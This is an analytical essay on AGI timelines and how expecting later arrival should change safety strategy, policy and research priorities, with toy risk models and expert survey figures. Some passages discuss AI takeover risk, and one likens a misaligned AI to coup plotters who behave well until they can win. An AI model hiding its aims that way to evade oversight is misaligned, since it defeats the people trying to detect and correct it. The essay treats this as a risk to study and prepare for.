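The simplest benefit is more safety research. "Safety progress takes time," writes Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Suppose the conditional risk would be *r*₀ if AGI arrived today, and that safety work removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year. After a delay of *t* years, the risk is:

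$$r(t) = r_0 (1-g)^t$$

If *r*₀ is 20% and *g* is 5%, waiting ten years lowers the risk to 12%. If *g* is zero, the risk is still 20% after any delay.

Forethought expects the resources for safety work to grow. It reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate, from 2027 to 2035, would make it two to six times as large. Safety wouldn't necessarily improve in proportion, since the community could shrink and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of research removes. There is good evidence for the growth, but the value of *g* is a guess.

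The value of an extra year for safety research may also depend on when it comes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) separates the wait for AGI from any pause after it. Before AGI, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI itself, they can test it, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, progress would slow to about its rate before AGI, and eventually to much less.

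If a year of work on the finished system halves the risk in the example above, a one-year pause after AGI would cut it from 20% to 10%, which is a larger reduction than ten extra years of waiting for AGI would bring. Someone who expects AGI next year and a careful pause could reasonably be less worried than someone who expects AGI in 2037 and no pause. Bostrom's pattern is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from plans for one, but he assumes the rates.

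Later arrival may also leave more time for a warning event. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a harmful AI event by 2050 and thought that, if it happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance it would come by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance of a warning by 2031 and 31% by 2035. By these estimates, AGI that arrives in 2050 is about four times as likely as AGI in 2031 to follow a disaster that made people take the danger seriously.

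People may not learn the right lesson from a warning, however. After the Hugging Face hack, LeCun blamed a badly designed sandbox, while others thought the agents were misaligned, so the two groups will want different precautions. The panel's forecasts are decent evidence that extra years would bring warnings, but weaker evidence that the warnings would make AGI safer.

Governments would also have longer to act. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them, but it shows that a government can act quickly. Building an institution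 that can judge whether AGI is safe is much harder than restricting one model, and takes years.

A slower spread gives companies and governments time to get used to AI before it becomes much more powerful. Forethought thinks officials might make better decisions with AI tools and that people might develop better defences against biological weapons. But more people would also have tools for making such weapons, and misinformation could make it harder to agree on policy. Forethought only weakly expects the overall effect to be good.

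Slow spread is also a poor defence against the danger Karpathy describes, because it helps most with mistakes that people notice. If people gradually hand over decisions and forget how to make them, a longer wait could mean they have handed over more by the time AGI arrives.

### Will anyone use the time?

Competition can leave developers no more time to slow down for safety work even if AGI arrives later. Carlsmith calls one form of restraint "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead of its rivals slows down to work on safety. The developer can do this only for as long as its lead lasts. A developer with a two-month lead has two months, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

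Carlsmith uses a simple race between two countries to show why each might rush, and why this isn't inevitable. Each thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a comparison, suppose that a country values a surviving world it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, one they share at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. The first country's average outcomes are:

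| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Rush | 50 | 33 |

Each side does best by matching its rival, going slowly if the rival does and rushing if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A credible agreement to go slowly could last because neither side would gain by breaking it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would do better by rushing whatever the other did. But Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe the 50% figure would rush anyway.

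There is strong evidence that competition discourages caution now. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to slow AI down, but that the heads of the AI companies want to act only if others do too. Slattery, an MIT researcher, similarly told MIT Sloan that labs and governments have limited incentives to slow down or to invest enough in safety. Competition in 2045 is less clear. Forethought thinks the US and China would then be about equally likely to lead, which would leave either country with less of a lead to give up by slowing down.

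The extra time could also be lost if people ignore the problem. In the older debate that Toner described, people with long timelines often concluded that AGI was too distant to work on. If everyone reasoned that way, the extra decades would add nothing to safety, so a late arrival date justifies low concern only if other people are worried enough to use the time.

Some people do use the extra time. In the Forethought essay that gave his 2038 median, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years before and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. This is good evidence that a decade is long enough to build a field, but it doesn't show how much safer the field has made AGI.

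Ord also worries that if many years pass without the dramatic effects that safety advocates warned about, the public may decide the warnings were wrong and stop listening. Bostrom similarly argues that if governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Both predictions are plausible, but neither author measures how long public concern lasts.

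### Cheaper computers and sudden jumps

Computers keep getting cheaper. If the cost of training a given AI system halved every year, a $1 billion training run would cost about $1 million after ten years. Thousands of organisations could afford to spend $1 million, compared with the handful of companies that could spend $1 billion today, so a government trying to stop a dangerous system would have many more places to watch.

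Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and wrote some of *AI 2040*, says one of the main risks of going too slowly is that researchers will become able to train a dangerous AI on the computers of an ordinary university department. The US and China could then no longer verify that nobody is doing so. He also thinks a long agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have, and that China might secretly keep some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. So the group wants to use the time gained by slowing down within a decade or two.

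The cost of a fixed amount of computing is falling, which is well documented, but people still disagree about how much computing AGI needs, and so about how dangerous this trend is. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, whatever governments do about big data centres. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. *AI 2040* does try to slow research on algorithms, but the first commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries at all. Kokotajlo's group thought this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

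Cheap computing could also make a later transition to advanced AI faster. Bostrom warns about an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and AI then leaps forward when the pause ends. People would have no chance to get used to the intermediate systems.

An overhang could also happen without a pause, depending on why AGI was late. If developers know how to build AGI but need more computing power than anyone can afford, they will build it as soon as they can afford it, probably at enormous cost, and will need still more chips to make it much more capable. If they are instead missing an idea, as Byrnes believes, chips will pile up for decades while they look for it, and the first AGI may run on a small fraction of them. Its developers could then quickly run thousands of copies or a much larger version. Forethought's argument that late AGI means slower progress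 afterwards fits the first case much better than the second. So someone who expects AGI late because LLMs will plateau has less reason to expect a gradual transition than someone who expects it late because chips are scarce.

### Research on systems that no longer exist

Extra years of safety research help less if developers abandon the kind of AI that researchers studied. Ord points out that transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, did not exist nine years ago, and that the next nine years could bring changes just as large. Forethought adds that the current kind of AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing first. The AGI that Byrnes expects might lack that advantage. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be an LLM, so in this respect arriving early could be safer.

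This is Forethought's strongest reason for doubting that delay helps. But safety research doesn't always become useless when designs change. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. Developers later used the same basic method to make LLMs more helpful and less harmful. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's Forethought essay expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones. There are examples on both sides, and whether current safety research will apply to AGI depends on a design that nobody has chosen yet.

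### Dangers that grow while people wait

Forethought thinks the overall risk of an AI takeover is quite likely to be lower on longer timelines. But people can also use AI to seize power for themselves, and Forethought's note suggests this danger doesn't fall steadily with time. Two of the note's contributors separately estimated the chance that, even without an AI takeover, fewer than 20 people would end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. The date in the table is the year by which AI can do all AI research.

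| AI research fully automated by | First contributor | Second contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 20% |
| 2035 | 20% | 14% |
| 2045 | 25% | 20% |

An early date is dangerous because AI might improve so fast that one company or government gains an overwhelming advantage. With a later date, China is more likely to be ahead, and both contributors think such a concentration of power is more likely under a Chinese lead. They also thought a longer wait would make wars and engineered pandemics more likely, since the world would spend more years with AI that can help make weapons but can't yet help much to defend against them. One put the chance of such a catastrophe at 3% for 2027 and 5% for 2045, and the other put it at 1.5% and 4.5%.

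The contributors call some of these numbers "illegible guesses". The differences between the dates are small, and the contributors say that estimating on a different day could easily have changed which date looked best. They initially expected later dates to be better in general, but gave up that view once they tried to put numbers on it.

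## What a longer horizon changes in safety work

Whether or not later AGI would be safer, an insider who expects it late has to decide what to do about safety in the meantime. They may be tempted to put off the work until AGI is closer.

### When to start

As Russell's asteroid example showed, whether waiting is safe depends on how long preparation takes. If AGI is *D* years away and adequate preparation takes *L* years, work has to begin by the time *D* falls to *L*. Anyone who feels no hurry in 2026 about AGI in 2046 is assuming that preparation takes well under twenty years, often without having tried to estimate how long it takes.

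Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. Byrnes objected in October 2025 that Bouchard seemed to be going straight from "AGI doesn't feel imminent" to the conclusion that there was still time to prepare. Bouchard replied that how early to start was a separate question, and that AGI work might need to begin now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away.

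Byrnes took Bouchard's late date for AGI as a sign of low concern, even though Byrnes himself is very worried about AGI and doesn't expect it soon. He had some grounds for this, because Bouchard had also called it unwise to plan one's life around speculative future science, and Byrnes thought almost any reader of that forum would take the post the same way. But Bouchard was right that when AGI will arrive and how much to worry about it are separate questions.

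Byrnes also rejects the rule of starting when *D* equals *L*. He calls it a "terrible model" because nobody will know either number until it's too late, and because there is already plenty of useful work to do. By then his own median was somewhat later than 2032, and he said his technical research hardly depended on the date.

Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly 20 years, and four guesses about how long preparation takes seem equally likely: 4, 12, 18 and 28 years. A planner who considers only the middle value, 15 years, will see no harm in waiting five years to start. After that wait, they will be ready only if preparation takes 4 or 12 years, a 50% chance. Starting at once would have given them a 75% chance, because they would also have been ready if preparation took 18 years.

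In practice the arrival date is uncertain too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 10 years, a 40% chance that it arrives in 20, and a 40% chance that it arrives in 40. For someone who waits *w* years, the chance of being ready is:

$$P(\text{ready}) = P(L \le D - w)$$

| Start | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 40 years | Overall chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
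| Now | 25% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| In 5 years | 25% | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| In 10 years | 0% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| In 20 years | 0% | 0% | 75% | 30% |

This forecaster's median is 2046, a long timeline by today's standards, but waiting five years still loses 10 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and the loss would be smaller if preparation were quick.

Some people would rather wait for a sign than choose a date, but Byrnes expects the sign to come very late. LeCun set out his design for human-level AI in a 2022 paper, and Byrnes responded that it had an unsolved alignment problem, which he says he is arguably the only person on Earth trying to solve. If such a design works, he expects most people to ignore it until it does something LLMs can't, and he guesses they would then have zero to two years to prepare. The shortest preparation in the example above takes four years.

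Bouchard's evidence is compatible with Byrnes's view because they count from different points. Bouchard counts from the first idea, and it took 41 years to get from backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom. Byrnes counts from when people start to pay attention, and agrees that the whole process takes much longer than seven years. AGI could therefore be a long way off and still arrive with very little warning.

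### Which work can wait

The table treats a year of work in 2026 as equal to a year of work in 2040, which is often wrong. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compared people planning for distant risks to a nearsighted person. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Someone who began later would have known what to work on.

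Ord thought specific research might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be closer to AGI's arrival. Other work is worth more early. Finding out that everyone is heading in the wrong direction helps most at the start, as does getting a degree or improving an organisation. Recruiting people also helps early because recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

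Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work productively on such a distant problem. He may have been right that he couldn't yet do useful technical research, but he could still have trained students who would do it later.

Ord's factors of ten are guesses, and he allowed exceptions, such as early research that helps a new field win academic respect. The 2017 work on learning from human feedback is a bigger exception than he suggested, since it was specific technical research that proved useful within about five years.

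### Dividing effort between early and late dates

Someone unsure when AGI will arrive also has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared safety work that would help if AGI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that.

He gave two reasons to favour the early scenarios even though they were less likely. First, people can see better what would help in them. Second, the late scenarios will receive far more work anyway, since there will be more time and probably more attention. His simplest model multiplies three ratios:

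$$\frac{\text{value of work for early AGI}}{\text{value of work for late AGI}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives in that period, *n* is how well people can aim today's work at that period, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before AGI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because extra work helps less when others are doing a lot. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of a researcher's time then adds ten times as much to that chance when the total is 1,000 years as when it is 10,000.

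Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate the three ratios, and the middle answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early AGI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AGI. But only five to eight people answered each question, and they disagreed widely. Combining the lowest answers would make early work worth an eighth as much as late work, while combining the highest would make it worth about 150 times as much.

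His second model counts only how work attracts more work. On the middle estimates, work for late AGI came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AGI. He concluded that the two kinds of work were similarly valuable and that people preparing for late AGI should concentrate on attracting others. He also concluded, more tentatively, that the early scenarios deserved more attention than they were getting.

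In the first model, with the middle estimates for the other two ratios, early work is more valuable unless early AGI is less than a fifteenth as likely as late AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert considered it about a third as likely, giving roughly 20% by 2039 and another 60% between then and 2100. Someone could therefore share the panel's date of 2050 or later and still think that most technical work should prepare for the 2030s. This conclusion depends heavily on the 2015 guess that late scenarios will receive ten times as much work. If they receive three times as much, early work is only about 1.5 times as valuable as late work.

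In *Broad Timelines*, the 2026 essay for Forethought that gave his 2038 median, Ord accepts the case for hedging against early AGI. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he thinks that while governments and academics prepare too little for early AGI, people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

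After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Toby Ord thought there wasn't time to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of its expected value, a smaller loss than he had assumed. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for timelines.

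How much to discount a safety project for the chance that AGI comes first depends heavily on the forecast. A project that produces its results at the start of 2037, and is worthless if AGI comes before then, keeps more than 80% of its expected value on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast about a 76% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by that date, which would leave the project about 24% of its value. He has since moved his dates earlier.

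Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, goes further than Ord. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the roughly 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. His timeline is one of the longest among worried insiders, and he is one of the most worried. He wrote that nobody has good reason to think any current idea would make AGI safe, and that everyone dies if AGI comes within five years.

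He therefore wants people who can't help within five years to stop agonising about it and work on what would help in 20 or 50. His own priority is technology to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people can solve alignment. He also argues that a shared forecast can distort funding even if it is correct. If every funder supports the few projects at the top of the same list, and the list favours projects that would help within ten years, a project that needs thirty years gets no funding.

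Benson-Tilsen's dates make early AGI between a fifteenth and a quarter as likely as late AGI. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, those odds make work aimed at early AGI between equally valuable and nearly four times as valuable as work aimed at late AGI. Benson-Tilsen favours the latter because the two disagree about how hard alignment is. Cotton-Barratt's model treats the difficulty as unknown, so a little more work always has some chance of being enough. But if alignment needs at least 10,000 researcher-years and early scenarios allow only 1,000, one more researcher-year in those scenarios achieves nothing.

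Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes the same pattern more generally. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will usually think most of the danger lies in scenarios where AGI comes unusually soon, and so has reason to focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may see hope only if AGI comes late. So when two people agree about when AGI will arrive, the more worried one may be the one working on projects that take decades.

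### What gains value and what loses it

| Work | With a longer horizon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Gains | Researchers can build one result on another and try approaches that may take decades |
| Training people | Gains | A student can become a senior scientist or official before AGI arrives |
| Institutions and treaties | Gain | Negotiators need time to build trust and find ways of checking compliance |
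| Emergency plans that use current techniques | Lose some | Developers may abandon those techniques |
| Influence over today's leading companies | Loses some | Other companies may be in the lead |

Forethought's note on short timelines gives examples of work whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Outreach to school and college students is worth much more if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027. The same is true of support for promising politicians in junior posts, who can rise to more powerful ones, and for AI safety research in China, which may be ahead by then. Detailed plans that rely only on methods available today are worth most if AGI comes soon.

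Treaties need time partly because good ways to verify them are hard to find. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear bombers. Each side had to see that the other had really destroyed its aircraft. Someone eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. Ord says people have ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. Checking that nobody is training a dangerous AI may well be harder, since a computer program is much easier to hide than a bomber.

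A longer horizon also changes what basic researchers should study. Byrnes wants researchers on brain-like AGI to work out how to give it good motives before they work out exactly how the brain learns. Once people know the learning method, anyone can try to build the system, with or without good motives. He has tried to persuade Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who shares his doubts about LLMs, to switch to the problem of motives. This work will matter much less if LLMs lead to AGI within a few years.

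Long-horizon safety research might be useful even if AGI arrives before people can finish it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that early AIs capable of research could take over a half-finished research programme and complete it much faster than people would. Without one, developers would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. This is a reason to write research programmes down clearly, but doing so helps only if the AIs can be trusted to do the work honestly.

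Work aimed at early AGI can also be useful later, because it trains researchers who can move to other problems. Delaney points out that people can switch from short-term to long-term work if AGI arrives late, whereas the reverse is much harder. That favours starting with the short-term work, except for tasks that can't be rushed at the end, such as negotiating a treaty or building a movement.

### What stays the same

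Alignment is an unsolved problem however far off AGI is, and minor failures may not warn people in time. Byrnes compares a misaligned AI to officers planning a coup, who usually wait until they expect to win instead of making feeble attempts first. A capable AI with bad motives could likewise behave well for as long as that served its purposes. If so, many years without incident before AGI would be weak evidence of safety, and researchers would still need ways to find out what a system is trying to do.

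AI can also be misused before AGI arrives. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues more broadly that if AGI takes 30 years instead of 3, change will come in stages, through increasingly powerful narrow systems that will influence institutions and values long before AGI exists. Someone with a long timeline should therefore expect more years with AI that is powerful but not general, which is a reason to care more about its misuse.

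Monitoring current systems matters for the same reason, and forecasters can also use it to find out that their dates are wrong, as the AI Futures Project did with METR's November report. People who expect AGI in 2050 have at least as much reason to want such measurements, because their forecasts would need a larger correction if they were wrong.

### Why safety leaders split by date

Among the safety leaders surveyed before the 2026 summit, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The whole group averaged −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

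A small part of the split may reflect lower concern, since later AGI forecasts were weakly associated with lower risk estimates. But a person can think a danger is grave and still think additional funding should go elsewhere.

Forethought explains one way longer timelines could change someone's priorities. The value of the future depends on the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future is if people avoid one. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40% if AGI comes in 2030 and 20% if it comes in 2040. With the later date, there is half as much takeover risk to remove, while improving the futures without a takeover becomes a third more valuable, because those futures are 80% likely instead of 60%. A person who expects AGI in 2040 could therefore shift towards improving those futures while still seeing a 20% chance of takeover.

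The attendees' other answers fit this account. They gave +0.78 to preventing people from using AI to seize power and +0.51 to "better futures" work, which is about making the world go well after AGI. Both matter mainly if humanity avoids an AI takeover.

Forethought's conclusions don't quite justify the split, though. It thinks that work to prevent AI takeover is probably most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, and that the other kind is most valuable if that takes more than 10. Half of the attendees expected AGI between 2031 and 2036, then 5 to 10 years away. So most people with "later" dates in this survey were still in the range where Forethought would prioritize preventing takeover.

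Only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research as one of up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. They may have expected others to take care of it. If AGI arrives later, governments and companies have more time to notice the problem and pay for solutions, so extra money from the AI safety community would add less. This is Cotton-Barratt's second reason for favouring early scenarios, and it would lead people who expect AGI later to look for neglected work.

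The event may also have influenced the answers. One commenter objected that the organisers had recommended memos urging more attention to people seizing power with AI, and that some attendees probably read them before answering. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading them. The memos could explain why the whole group favoured that topic, but they wouldn't obviously explain why people's views on misaligned AI differed depending on when they expected AGI.

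### Should scarce effort go to present harms?

A policymaker could accept all of this and still decline to spend money on AGI in 2046 while AI is causing harm now. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that forecasts can be reasonable up to about five years out but are almost useless for policy beyond ten. Governments have limited resources and regulation slows innovation, so the critic wanted them to concentrate on observable harms such as scams, copyright infringement and hateful fake media. The critic favoured professional standards for AI companies, similar to those for lawyers, and testing models for dangerous behaviour before release.

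If forecasts beyond ten years are useless, however, so is the forecast that AGI is thirty years away. The critic's argument supports not knowing the date, and someone who doesn't know the date can't use a long timeline as a reason to wait. Byrnes compares refusing to prepare for a danger because it might not happen to putting a heater next to the curtains because the house might not burn down. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

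The critic also said that estimates of extinction risk from technology should start from zero, because humanity has never gone extinct. In 1944, the same method would have put the chance of nuclear war destroying a city at zero. Past frequencies are useful for estimating the risk of common events like house fires, but they are little help with a technology that nobody has built.

Work on present harms also competes with work on future harms less than the objection suggests. Testing models before release helps catch both scams and early signs of misalignment, and better computer security protects against both criminals and rogue AI agents. In 2023 Hinton said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, though he considered AI replacing people as the dominant intelligence a more serious threat.

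Work on present harms and work on AGI risk compete for some things, such as specialists' time. The case for putting present harms first is strongest against detailed technical work on a kind of AGI that may be decades off. Ord thought such work might be worth less than a tenth as much if done now as if done later. An official who expects AGI in 2050 could reasonably put most of this year's budget into present harms.

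But that isn't a reason to spend nothing on the rest. The critic objected to costly, questionable policies based on guesses about distant events, but praised the US State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose staff work around the clock to keep in touch with other countries and reduce the chance of war by miscalculation. Even *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* leaves room for disagreement about what form precautions should take. One cheap precaution would be a small permanent office of AI specialists, who could ask for a larger budget if forecasts shortened as suddenly as they did in November.
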